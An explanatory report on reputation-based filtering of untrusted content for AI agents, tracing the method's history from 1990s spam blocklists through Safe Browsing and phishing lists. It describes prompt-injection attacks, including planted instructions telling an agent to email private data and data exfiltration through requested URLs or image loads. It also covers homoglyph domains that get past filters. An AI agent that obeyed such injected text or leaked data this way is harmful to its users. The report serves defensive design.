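# Reputation-based filtering of untrusted content for AI agents and its failure modes

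## What source reputation is and why it is used to protect AI agents

Source reputation is a judgement about a sender, address or website based on its past record. Mail servers and web browsers use it to decide what to admit before they examine the content, or instead of examining it. Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010) dates the practice to 1997, when the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began sharing a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. Developers now apply the same idea to AI agents, which read pages, messages and files written by strangers, some of whom are trying to take control of the agent.

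In this report, an agent is an AI system built on a language model that reads outside content and acts for a user, for example by browsing or running code. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses a broader working description that includes any system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

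### How text on a page becomes an instruction

When a user asks an agent to summarize a link, the model decides to open it, a server retrieves the page's full text, and the model uses that text to write an answer. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the manual for one such feature, describes this process. The model receives the page's text and the user's request in a single stream. If the page includes a line claiming that the user wants private data emailed to a certain address, the model may well send it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, rated the chance as very good. Bare commands work less well on newer models, and attackers have moved towards social engineering. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email, written as routine correspondence about a restructuring, that worked on ChatGPT in half of the test runs.

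Prompt injection is text that someone places in content an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model can't enforce that separation because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly, and advises designers to limit the harm a system can do when an injection succeeds.

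Inspecting content for attacks, the obvious alternative to judging its source, is unlikely to work well on its own. An attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, so a filter for known phrases misses most versions. OpenAI compares detecting the more elaborate attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A list of sources avoids this problem because its operator has to judge only who published a sentence, not whether the sentence is manipulative.

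### Blocklists, allowlists and scores

*An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) defines reputation, for internet services generally, as "the estimation in which an identifiable actor is held". Reputation is therefore a further judgement, made after the actor's identity is established. In email, for example, a system of cryptographic signatures called DKIM lets a recipient confirm which domain signed a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. Bad actors adopted DKIM faster than good ones, hoping that recipients would mistake a confirmed identity for honesty.

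A filter that uses a blocklist refuses the sources on the list and admits all others. With an allowlist, it admits the sources on the list and refuses all others or requires approval for them. Many email blocklists are DNSBLs, which their operators publish through the domain name system (the internet's directory of names) so that a mail server can check a sender with one query. The format has spread beyond email, and *DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) mentions its use in chat networks, web access control and transaction checks.

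A reputation score expresses a degree rather than a yes or no. In Borenstein and Kucherawy's scheme, it has two parts: an assertion about the source, such as "sends spam", and a rating that typically runs from 0.0 (no support for the assertion) to 1.0 (full agreement). The assertion matters for agents because a source's good record on one assertion is little evidence of its record on another. SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation service for web browsing, covers phishing, malware and technical-support scams. Eric Lawrence, who works on SmartScreen, writes in *AI Injection Attacks* that he thinks it very unlikely that such a service would even recognise a site carrying out prompt injection.

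### One lookup, step by step

In every lookup, the software extracts an identifier from the incoming content, queries a list, and uses the answer in its own decision. With a DNSBL, this takes one exchange. A mail server that receives a connection from the network address 192.0.2.99 reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the list, and asks the domain name system for `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. If a record comes back, conventionally with the value 127.0.0.2, the address is on the list.

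Web addresses take more work, because one page can have many spellings and belongs to several larger units at once. Google's *URLs and Hashing* and Google's *Real Time Mode* document the procedure for Safe Browsing, Google's list of unsafe sites:

1. The client, such as a browser, cleans the address. It puts the host name in lower case, decodes escaped characters and resolves detours in the path, so that variant spellings come out alike.
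2. It derives the strings to test. From `a.b.com/1/2.html?param=1` it forms eight, from the full address down to `b.com/`. The maximum is 30, from five versions of the host and six of the path.
3. It computes a hash of each string, a fixed-length fingerprint, and looks for it in a stored collection of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds one there, it checks only the threat lists stored on the device.
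4. Otherwise, unless a recent answer is still in its memory, the client sends Google the first four bytes of each hash. Many addresses share any given four bytes, so the query does not disclose the exact page. Google returns the full hashes of known threats that begin the same way.
5. A full match gives the verdict UNSAFE, and no match gives SAFE. If the query fails, the verdict is UNSURE and the client falls back on its stored threat lists.
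6. The client acts. On an UNSAFE verdict it may show a warning, move a message to the spam folder or ask the user to confirm.

The cleaning in step 1 does not catch everything. Anthropic warns that a domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to a well-known one and get past a filter, because the software treats it as a different domain.

### The unit of judgement

The unit that a listing applies to determines who can be penalized for someone else's conduct. The oldest unit is the network address, which once usually identified one machine but no longer does, because internet providers now put many customers behind one address. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, put the number at hundreds or even thousands. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, examined 151 public blocklists and found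 shared or reassigned addresses on 53–60% of them. A single listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days.

A single IP address can also be too narrow a unit to block. Padmanabhan, in measurements published by RIPE Labs, found that customers of the provider Orange received a new address after even the shortest outage, so a blocked user could get around the block by restarting a device. Blocking the whole surrounding range would affect other users and often still miss the intended one, because new addresses frequently fall in a different range.

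Domains and hosts match ownership more closely. A domain is the name someone registers, such as `example.com`, and a host is one named machine or service under it, such as `docs.example.com`. Google's clients identify the registered name using the Public Suffix List, which contains suffixes such as `co.uk` under which people can register names like `example.co.uk`. A listing for a domain usually covers every host under it, which is too broad when a university or hosting company lets hundreds of people run their own hosts. A listing for a single host avoids this problem, but the owner can create another host in minutes.

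Even a single host can be too coarse a unit to rate, and for agents this is the harder problem. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions and separated first-party content, which the site's operator publishes, from third-party content such as comments and job postings. Both kinds come from the same host, so a host-based list must either allow a hostile comment along with the rest of a reputable site or block the whole site.

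Judging the exact web address is more precise, but an attacker can change one character to get an address with no record. Google's procedure tests several units at once, so the operator can list a page, a folder or an entire domain. The account is the unit closest to an author, such as a seller, a commenter or an email correspondent. An agent that handles mail can restrict itself to trusted senders, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Judging accounts is harder on the web, because the platform records which account wrote what, while an outside list has only the address of the page, and new accounts are easy to create.

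### Two jobs for one list

A browser's reputation list is mostly meant to keep people away from bad sites. An agent's list is meant to keep out hostile text and also to stop private data from leaving. These two jobs are easy to confuse because both start with a web address. OpenAI distinguishes them using two terms from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that does damage in the wrong context. The first job closes off the source, and the second closes off one kind of sink.

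An AI agent can leak data through the address it requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example, in which a link to a car-search service includes the user's city and so tells the service that the user lives in London. An attacker can use the same mechanism by persuading the agent to open an address on the attacker's site that contains private information. The site logs the address, so the attacker has the data before any page comes back. Loading an image is enough to send such a request. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a series of these attacks on agents, and in 95% of the successful cases the final answer looked harmless because the leak had happened in the request. An allowlist of domains stopped all data from reaching clearly external attacker domains, although the researchers caution that such lists are harder to run in practice than in a test.

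Trusted sites often forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin on an approved domain and end on an attacker's. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) replaces the check on a site's reputation with a narrower check of whether a crawler with no access to users' conversations has already seen the exact address in public. If it has, the address is much less likely to contain one user's secrets. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it doesn't keep out harmful instructions, which OpenAI acknowledges may still appear on a page at a well-known address. Blocking everything an agent sends out would stop it from leaking what it knows, but hostile text could still distort its answer or its other actions.

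### Errors, and sources with no record

A false positive occurs when a list blocks a harmless source, and a false negative occurs when it lets a harmful one through. In email, a false positive means the user misses a wanted message, while a false negative lets in spam or malware. When an agent is reading the sources, a false positive may be hard to notice, because the agent turns to another page and the user reads an answer without learning what is missing. If the software asks the user whether to proceed, frequent false positives also let harmful sources through, because people get used to clicking through warnings, including the correct ones.

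The harm from a false positive depends on what the software does with the verdict. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) reports a survey of 65 network operators, of whom 85% used external blocklists. About 59% used lists to block traffic directly, and 35% used them to send traffic for closer inspection, where a wrong listing mainly delays traffic rather than dropping it.

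Most sources have no record of either kind, so every list needs a rule for them. A typical mail server accepts a connection from an address that appears on no list, which Levine describes as the usual case for legitimate mail. The older Safe Browsing design treated websites the same way. In Google's *Local List Mode*, the client contacts the server only when a site matches the stored threat list, and it allows all other sites. As threats multiplied and moved faster, the stored lists fell behind, and Google's *Overview* of the current version describes a change from "allow-by-default" to "check-by-default". An unfamiliar address now triggers a fresh query, but the verdict is still SAFE if Google has no threat recorded for it.

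A reputation score can also fail to distinguish a clean record from no record. In the companion standard for email senders from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, a spam rating of 0.0 means that no data support the claim that the sender sends spam. A sender with a clean ten-year record can therefore get the same 0.0 as one that first appeared this morning.

An allowlist instead blocks unknown sources by default, which excludes most of the web. Someone also has to compile it, and Lawrence knows of no true list of trustworthy sites. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or scams, but many of those sites carry comments and advertisements by strangers. The remaining option is to refer unknown sources to a person or to a slower check. This seems the most reasonable rule for an agent whose mistakes have serious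 consequences, but it takes up the user's attention, which agents are largely meant to save.

### Five recurring problems

Email and browser reputation lists have had several problems since 1997, and the conditions for all of them also exist with AI agents. Lists block innocent parties who share an address, host or provider with an abuser. Those parties then dispute their listing, and someone has to decide whether, when and on what terms to remove them. Attackers practise source rotation, moving to new addresses, domains or accounts once the old ones are listed. Some also attempt list poisoning, feeding the operator false evidence so that an innocent source is listed or a malicious one gains trust.

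The fifth problem is that using an outside list gives its operator some control over incoming content, as Borenstein and Kucherawy point out. The operator may be biased or may be compromised by an attack. Operators also lose interest. A few shut down their email blocklists by listing every address on the internet, and any mail server still relying on one of those lists could start refusing all its mail.

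## 1997–2003: the first spam blocklists and the bystanders they blocked

Paul Vixie blocked spam by its source before he had a list to share. In an August 1996 message quoted by Kaufman (1996), he recommended the null route, a setting that makes a router discard everything addressed to a chosen network. The spammer's first packet still reaches the mail server, but the router discards the server's reply, so the connection never completes. In January 1997, a carrier wrote to NANOG, the North American network operators' mailing list, that it could not filter the content passing through its lines. Vixie (1997) replied that privacy law did stop carriers from judging mail by its content, but that they could act on "knowledge of the source".

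### From a routing feed to a DNS query

In 1997, Vixie and Dave Rand started the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), which distributed null routes to subscribing networks. Subscribers' routers received the listed addresses through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another where to send traffic, and discarded any traffic bound for those addresses. By 3 June, Vixie had 22 networks on the feed and 15 waiting. Six weeks later he counted 25, with another 50 to add, and said he would list only people who persisted in sending or relaying unsolicited mail. Bush (1997), in *BGP blackholing spam*, urged other operators to take the feed and pass it on. Each recipient had to indemnify Vixie, which suggests that he already expected legal trouble. The list became part of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which Vixie co-founded.

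A null route cuts off web pages and all other traffic along with mail. Many network managers wanted to block only mail and weren't prepared to use a routing feed, so Rand and Vixie also published the list through the domain name system. Levine records that this version, the first DNSBL, quickly became more popular than the routing feed.

The Open Relay Database (ORDB), a later list of insecure mail servers, used the same format. Suppose that a mail server checking this list receives a connection from 72.14.246.240, one of Gmail's machines:

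1. The mail server reverses the address, adds the list's zone (the part of the domain name system where the operator publishes entries) and asks for `240.246.14.72.relays.ordb.org`.
2. If the address is not on the list, the response is "no such name". The mail server tries its next list, or accepts the connection.
3. If the address is on the list, the response is the usual `127.0.0.2`. This code comes from a range that computers reserve for talking to themselves, so software that mistakes it for a real destination sends nothing across the internet.
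4. The mail server may also request a text record giving the reason for the listing, which it can copy into its rejection message.

Some operators use other final numbers to show why an address is listed. Levine notes that mail servers mostly ignore the difference and treat any such response as a listing.

### What earned a listing

Blocklists soon began listing addresses for more reasons. Vixie's RBL originally targeted persistent spammers at fixed addresses. Lewis and Sergeant recount that it hurt these spammers enough that they began sending mail through other people's unsecured servers. New lists therefore covered open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages from anyone to anyone. MAPS's own relay list contained relays that spammers had already abused, while a rival called ORBS listed relays whether or not any spam had passed through them. An ORBS listing was therefore evidence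 that a server was badly configured, but much weaker evidence that its owner sent spam.

To find open relays, blocklist operators had to test strangers' mail servers. ORBZ, another relay list, sent test messages with oddly formed envelopes that could put Lotus Domino mail servers into a loop, and one server crashed. According to The Register (2002), ORBZ's administrator, Ian Gulliver, closed the list in March 2002, citing criminal charges over the tests. Lewis and Sergeant later advised operators to test a server only when they have a specific reason to suspect it, and never in a way that harms it.

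MAPS also listed companies that sent no spam but supported spammers, such as hosts of websites advertised in spam. In a 1997 interview with the magazine SunWorld, Vixie called this the most controversial thing he did, because it was "censorship of something that isn't spam". A mail server that didn't distinguish between the list's codes treated a spammer, a careless administrator and a spammer's web host the same way.

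### Peacefire and its neighbours

Blocking a spammer's provider also blocks the provider's other customers. By June 1997 Vixie had blocked large parts of the network of AGIS, an American provider, and was getting occasional complaints from people who couldn't reach someone sharing address space with a spammer. Early in 1998 the RBL listed Netcom, a large internet provider, for more than a month. *Netcom Escapes Anti-Spam Blackhole* (1998) reports that many subscribers' mail bounced with a cryptic error message, and describes MAPS as a campaign to press providers into changing their policies.

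The best-documented case from these years is that of Peacefire, a group that campaigned for teenagers' free speech and criticized web-filtering software. Media3, a Massachusetts company, hosted its site. In December 2000, Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* reported that MAPS had listed one block of 256 Media3 addresses in June and five more in November, about 1,500 in all. MAPS objected that Media3 hosted sellers of bulk-mailing software and refused to make its customers stop advertising their sites through spam, but it did not allege that any of the listed addresses had sent spam. Media3 replied that it did not tolerate sites that promoted themselves through spam.

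MarketingMasters.com, one of the software sellers, had the address 209.211.253.74, and Peacefire had 209.211.253.169. A lookup returned the same listing and reason for both. Slashdot's examples of other blocked sites included the official site of Cary, North Carolina, the sites of two romance novelists, and one offering bowling tips. MAPS could have listed the seller alone, because Media3 had given every website its own address, as MAPS advised hosts to do for that purpose.

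For most RBL subscribers, who used the DNS version, the listing affected only mail. AboveNet, a large carrier whose chief technology officer was a co-founder of MAPS, blocked web traffic too. Customers of smaller providers that bought their connections from AboveNet also lost access to the site. Peacefire learned of the block only when confused readers wrote in. Slashdot readers disputed how common such blocking was, and one guessed that 95% of subscribers filtered only mail. The block disappeared almost as soon as the article came out. That evening, Peacefire's Bennett Haselton found he could again reach sites connected through AboveNet, although Peacefire's address was still on the RBL.

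Internet News' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001) reported in August that MAPS had agreed in a settlement to remove Media3's mail servers from the list. By then Peacefire's address block had been on the list for about fourteen months because of a dispute in which it had no part.

### Escalation as a method

The operators of the Spam Prevention Early Warning System (SPEWS) made this kind of pressure routine. They were anonymous, and they listed the address ranges of providers that hosted spammers and did little to stop them, according to MDWiki's *Spam Prevention Early Warning System*. Hansel (2002), in *Quick Comment as a NANOG lurker and SPEWS lurker*, described the sequence:

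1. SPEWS lists the spammer's own addresses.
2. If the provider does nothing, SPEWS adds neighbouring blocks. The customers there complain to the provider or leave.
3. If the provider still does nothing, SPEWS widens the listing again.
4. Finally it lists the whole provider.

The NANOG message *Re: SPEWS?* (2002) quotes Steven J. Sobol, who justified the tactic on the grounds that a provider is more likely to listen to its paying customers than to outsiders. He reserved it for cases where every other approach to the provider had failed.

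The web host Interland had housed almost a hundred spam sites over time and, according to anti-spam groups, ignored requests to remove them. SPEWS, a spam blocklist, listed all of Interland's addresses. ClickZ's *When Spam Policing Gets Out of Control* reports that this got the company's attention, but that networks using SPEWS also blocked 400,000 legitimate customers until the listing ended.

SPEWS could also widen a listing after the provider had acted. In December 2002, Segal asked NANOG for help on behalf of Futureway, a Canadian network (Segal 2002, *Spam. Again*). A customer of one of Futureway's customers had hired someone to advertise its website by spam. Futureway had null-routed the site's single address, but SPEWS still listed a range of 8,192 addresses, and mail from servers throughout the range was refused.

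Liska (2002) pointed out that spammers could exploit this tactic by opening accounts at one provider after another, drawing more and more innocent addresses into SPEWS until mail administrators found it useless and dropped it. Even without sabotage, SPEWS became a worse guide to who sent spam each time it widened a listing, because the listing of an added address was evidence only about the provider's behaviour.

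Like SPEWS, which stopped updating in August 2006, the blocklist operator Spamhaus drew such criticism. In *The Destiny of Blacklists*, Graham accused Spamhaus, which had started with a cleaner reputation, of adopting MAPS's tactics. John Reid of Spamhaus denied this. He said Spamhaus listed an entire host only when the host made clear that it would keep serving spammers, and that some of these hosts took on innocent customers as camouflage.

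### "An opinion, freely adopted"

List operators and their supporters typically answered complaints by saying that a list blocks nothing by itself. When a columnist called Vixie a vigilante in 1997, Jon Lewis (1997) replied in *Paul Vixie is a Vigilante?* that the feed affected only the networks that used it, and that he knew of no law requiring every part of the internet to communicate with every other part. Jeremiah Kristal, quoted by Halmu (2001) in *RE: Stealth Blocking*, added that MAPS acted only on nominations from third parties and confirmed them through a slow process. Lewis and Sergeant formally stated that operators are "expressing an opinion" and that an administrator who acts on it is responsible for the consequences.

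Critics replied that the people affected had not chosen the blocking. Civil-liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to providers that blocked sites without telling their customers. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Coalition statement against "stealth blocking"* (2001) described users who saw only an error suggesting that a site was down, and support staff who knew nothing of the blocking and told callers that there was none. The groups claimed, without citing a survey, that over 99% of users never found out. Haselton likewise told The Register (2001) that hardly anyone downstream of a blocking network realized what was happening.

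The operators' argument holds for an administrator who reads a list's policy and decides to use the list. It is much weaker for the blocked sender, who has no contract with either the list operator or the recipient's provider. Recipients can in principle switch providers, as several Slashdot readers argued, but only if they know that mail is missing. Escalation weakens the argument further, because widening a listing puts pressure on a provider only if many mail servers use the list to block mail. An operator who escalates is therefore relying on the same blocking that operators disclaim responsibility for when they call their lists "opinion".

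Lewis and Sergeant accept broad listings, and even "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, as long as the operator discloses the practice. They do not try to settle which listings are fair. Disclosure protects administrators who read a list's policy, but it helps bystanders only if those administrators decide against using the list.

### When a list dies

In August 2003 attackers flooded Osirusoft, a service that distributed SPEWS and several relay lists, with junk traffic. Its operator, Joe Jared, gave up and listed every address on the internet. Herbert (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, passed on Jared's request that people stop using the service. Mail servers that still consulted it rejected all mail, reportedly including those of the US Federal Trade Commission. Scheidell (2003), in *Someone hacked anti-spam database*, took the result for a break-in. Larholm (2003)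 replied that the change looked like a deliberate way to get the attention of users who had not noticed the attack. Other operators closed their lists that season because they had suffered similar attacks or feared them. CircleID's *Blacklists Down from Fear of DDoS* reported that Compu.net closed its list out of fear.

ORDB's volunteers announced on 18 December 2006 that the service would shut down that day, and for the next fifteen months queries timed out. Then, on 25 March 2008, ORDB began reporting every address as listed. In *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*, Siles (2008) reproduced the rejection received by a Gmail server at the address used in the worked example above. Many spam filters consulted ORDB by default, so some administrators may never have chosen it. In *emails in jeopardy*, Aarnio (2008), a postmaster for the Linux kernel's mailing lists, counted about a dozen recipient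 domains that were bouncing mail because of ORDB.

Levine's *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015) explains why so many servers keep querying lists that have shut down. Administrators ask friends which lists to use, enter the names in a configuration file and forget them. When an operator closes a list, announcements and empty responses barely reduce the traffic, because nobody is watching. Levine, who runs a small list, set up a false listing for every address under a common misspelling of its name, with an insulting message for the logs. Several years later, the misconfigured servers were still querying it.

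Lewis and Sergeant forbid operators to close a list by listing the whole internet. They recommend giving at least a month's warning and then pointing queries to name servers that don't exist, which slows lookups but doesn't produce false listings. The operator should also keep the domain registered indefinitely. If it lapses, a speculator may buy it and point every name under it to a "for sale" page, and poorly written mail software will then treat every sender as listed.

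SORBS, a relay and spam list that began in the early 2000s, had a more orderly end. By then it had changed hands twice and belonged to the security company Proofpoint. Its founder announced in *sorbs is gone* (Sullivan, 2024) that Proofpoint would empty the zones and then park the domain on dedicated "decommissioning" servers. Proofpoint switched off the service on 5 June 2024, and Techzine's *Proofpoint discontinues anti-spam service SORBS* (2024) reported that the data was gone from all 18 lists. An empty list rejects no legitimate mail, but a mail server that relies on it alone loses its spam protection without any sign of a fault.

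### Checking a remote verdict

Levine's remedy is a test that client software can run by itself. Every working DNSBL should list the address 127.0.0.2 and should not list 127.0.0.1. If neither address is listed, the list is empty or gone. If both are, the list is returning a positive answer for everything. Levine suggests running this test weekly and ignoring any list that fails.

The Safe Browsing procedure described earlier returns UNSURE when a query fails. That would handle the fifteen months when ORDB did not respond, but not March 2008, when its responses were prompt, correctly formed and all wrong. Mail servers and AI agents that rely on remote verdicts therefore need test cases with known answers as well as a rule for timeouts. They should also limit the harm one bad list can do. After a SORBS outage, SANS Internet Storm Center advised administrators to consult at least two lists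 or, better, to use a listing as only one factor in the decision.

None of these checks would have detected the problem at Media3, because the RBL was working as its operators intended. A test query would have confirmed that. The meaning of a listing had changed from "this address sends spam" to "this address belongs to a company we are in dispute with", and an administrator could learn this only by reading MAPS's policies and the evidence behind its entries.

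## 2001–2020: attackers who change addresses faster than lists can follow

Peacefire stayed at one address for the fourteen months that MAPS listed it, so the listing affected it the whole time. A spammer can avoid this by moving to a new address with no record. In 2001 and 2002, while administrators were still arguing over MAPS and SPEWS, researchers worked out what happens when new identities cost little or nothing.

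### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation communities such as eBay and online support groups can sustain if their members can change names freely. In one case they cite, a woman told invented stories of illness and abuse to a support group for people with eating disorders. When its members found her out, she did the same in other groups.

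Their model is a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 unit. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round a fraction α of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

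If names are permanent, the players can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, this threat doesn't deter cheating, because a cheater can return in the next round as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that everyone stops cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

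Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer always cooperates with an established player, who cheats the newcomer with probability q. For a large population in which mistakes are rare, the necessary value of q follows from what a cheat gains and loses:

1. An established player who cheats another one earns 2 units instead of 1, a gain of 1.
2. With probability 1 − α, the cheat is still in the game in the next round and has to take a new name.
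3. As a newcomer, the cheat meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and with probability q then loses 1 unit instead of earning 1. The cheat also gives up the chance to exploit a newcomer, which was worth αq. Together these losses come to q(2 − α).
4. Cheating stops being worthwhile when (1 − α) × q(2 − α) is at least 1. The smallest sufficient q is therefore 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them. Each of those meetings produces 1 unit in total instead of 2, so the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. If a quarter leave, it falls to about 0.86. In general, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population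 is large and people occasionally make mistakes.

The small loss that brings the average down to 0.95 falls entirely on newcomers. In the same example, an honest newcomer expects to lose about 0.05 units in the first round, while an established player expects to earn about 1.06. The newcomer is at a disadvantage only because other people could be using new names to escape their records. Dues take many forms in practice. For example, an eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods.

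An entry fee would let established players trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude some newcomers. Friedman and Resnick give an example with α = 0.1 in which a fee bothers wealthy players only a hundredth as much as it bothers poor ones. The fee must exceed 100 to outweigh what a wealthy player gains by cheating once. A poor player, who expects to earn at most 10 during their entire time in the game, won't pay that much to join. Similarly, if registrars priced domains high enough to deter a successful bank fraudster, many hobbyists and small charities could no longer afford one.

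Friedman and Resnick preferred a third party that issues each person one lasting name per community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the issuer certify a name without seeing it, so people stay anonymous but can't escape a bad record by changing names. Anyone could still join under an uncertified name, but other members would treat that as a sign of bad intentions.

### One attacker posing as many

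An issuer of such names has to be able to tell whether two applicants are different people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard this is without a central authority. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case one of them is hostile. This precaution fails if one person controls all of those computers. Ratings that average many reviewers' opinions have the same weakness.

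Without an authority, a computer can test whether strangers are distinct only by setting them a task too large for one machine to do several times over, such as solving a puzzle for each identity within a time limit. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with many times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as that many participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, someone with 500 times its computing power can claim 500 identities.
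- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker can pass it again and again under new names, without limit.
- If accepted members can vouch for new ones, an attacker who controls enough accepted identities can vouch for any number of false ones.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can collect vouchers for several identities. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of 50 vouchers, the attacker can obtain 20.

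Douceur added that many systems implicitly depend on a central authority. A system that identifies computers by network address, for example, depends on the bodies that hand out addresses, and a change in how they assign them can undermine its security. DNSBLs also depend on these bodies. They work only to the extent that getting another address is hard or expensive for a spammer.

### When rotation pays

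A simple model shows what a list operator can do about this. Rotation pays as long as

*earnings per hour × hours until listing > price of a new identity.*

Suppose a phishing site, which imitates a bank or shop to collect passwords, earns its owner $5 an hour for 16 hours before browsers block it. If a new domain costs $12 including setup, the owner earns $80 per domain and keeps $68. The prices are only illustrative, but the delay is realistic. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Sunrise to Sunset* that browser warnings against a phishing site peaked about 16 hours after its first victim arrived. The table shows how various changes affect the profit.

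| Situation | Earnings before listing | Cost of identity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing after 16 hours | $80 | $12 | $68 |
| Listing after 2 hours | $10 | $12 | −$2 |
| New identities cost $100 | $80 | $100 | −$20 |
| Filters cut a new domain's traffic by 90% | $8 | $12 | −$4 |
| Filters refuse domains under 30 days old, and the attacker stores domains for $1 each | $80 | $13 | $67 |
| Listing after 2 hours, but the attacker breaks into an existing site for $1 | $10 | $1 | $9 |

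Faster listing always reduces the attacker's profit, but it stops rotation only when the delay falls below a threshold, which is 2.4 hours in this case. An operator who cuts the delay from 16 hours to 3 removes most of the profit, but the attacker still makes $3 per domain. Operators could also list sites sooner by requiring less evidence, but this would produce more false warnings.

Distrust of new domains works only if the attacker can't wait it out. A 90% cut in traffic makes the attack unprofitable, but an honest new shop also loses nine-tenths of its visitors for as long as filters treat it as new. A minimum age is easier on honest newcomers who can plan ahead, but attackers can plan ahead too, by buying domains in bulk and leaving them idle for a month. Newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's game can't wait out their dues, because the dues consist of accepting bad treatment. An attacker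 can also skip the wait by buying an expired domain that still has a good reputation.

An attacker who breaks into someone else's site doesn't have to buy a new domain or overcome the distrust of new domains. Oest and colleagues note that criminals sell phishing kits, which contain ready-made phishing sites, together with tools for installing them on hacked servers. The attacker then pays almost nothing to use a domain with years of clean history, and the owner's domain ends up on the blocklist.

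### Spam from addresses that appear once

Jung and Sit (2004) found that DNSBLs listed 80% of the addresses that had sent spam in their traffic records. But Ramachandran and Feamster point out in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006) that this figure describes the lists two months after the traffic. An address added in the meantime counted toward the 80% even if all of its spam had already arrived.

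Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no legitimate email addresses, so all the mail it received was spam. They collected over 10 million messages in the 17 months from August 2004. As each message arrived, their server looked up the sender's IP address on eight DNSBLs.

Nearly 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one of the eight lists, but even SpamCop, the list that caught the most, would have stopped only about half. Using all eight would have stopped much more of the spam but also blocked more legitimate mail, since several of the more aggressive lists were known for false positives.

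Ramachandran and Feamster compared their records with the addresses of 117,268 computers infected by Bobax, a worm that let criminals send spam through other people's Windows machines, to see how individual senders behaved. Their domain had received spam from 4,693 of these addresses. More than 65% of the 4,693 sent it spam only once, and about three-quarters were active for less than two minutes. A recipient who kept a private blocklist would have gained little by adding these addresses.

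The infected machines were more likely than the average spam source to be on a shared list, although Ramachandran and Feamster had expected the lists to do badly against such short-lived senders also. They explained that other domains had probably already received spam from the same machines. This is good evidence for pooling reports, because a source that is new to one recipient is often known to others. The evidence applies only to attackers who reuse a source against many targets.

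A small group of spammers used a method that even the pooled lists often missed. They announced a false route to a huge block of addresses, many of them unused, sent spam from addresses scattered across the block, and withdrew the route soon afterwards. On 30 September 2005, for example, a route to every address beginning with 61, almost 17 million addresses, appeared briefly through a Japanese network while spam arrived from the block. Only about half of the senders that used such short-lived routes were on any of the eight lists. Over four months, about 1% of the spam came over routes that lasted less than a day, although the share reached 10% at times. The method took skill, but a spammer who controlled a block of that size could switch to new addresses with almost no extra effort.

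All these figures come from a single domain, as Ramachandran and Feamster acknowledge, so they don't measure the share of spam that lists would have caught across the internet.

### How a phishing page gets onto a browser's list

Email lists judge a sender from the mail it has sent. The operator of a browser list usually has to look at the page itself, which takes time and gives the attacker a chance to interfere. The lookup described earlier for Safe Browsing only finds entries that are already there. Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk on measuring phishing defences, outlines how a page becomes an entry:

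1. Someone reports the address to the list operator or to another anti-phishing organization.
2. The operator's crawler, a program that opens web pages automatically, visits the address.
3. The operator's system classifies what the crawler received.
4. If the classification is phishing, the operator adds the address to the list. Otherwise the operator ignores the report.

Microsoft's SmartScreen does the same job for the Edge browser. According to Oest and colleagues, the service behind a browser's check may be a list of known addresses or a classifier that uses heuristics, meaning rules of thumb about what phishing looks like. A list can't trigger a warning until the four steps above are complete, but a classifier can in principle detect a phishing page the first time anyone visits it.

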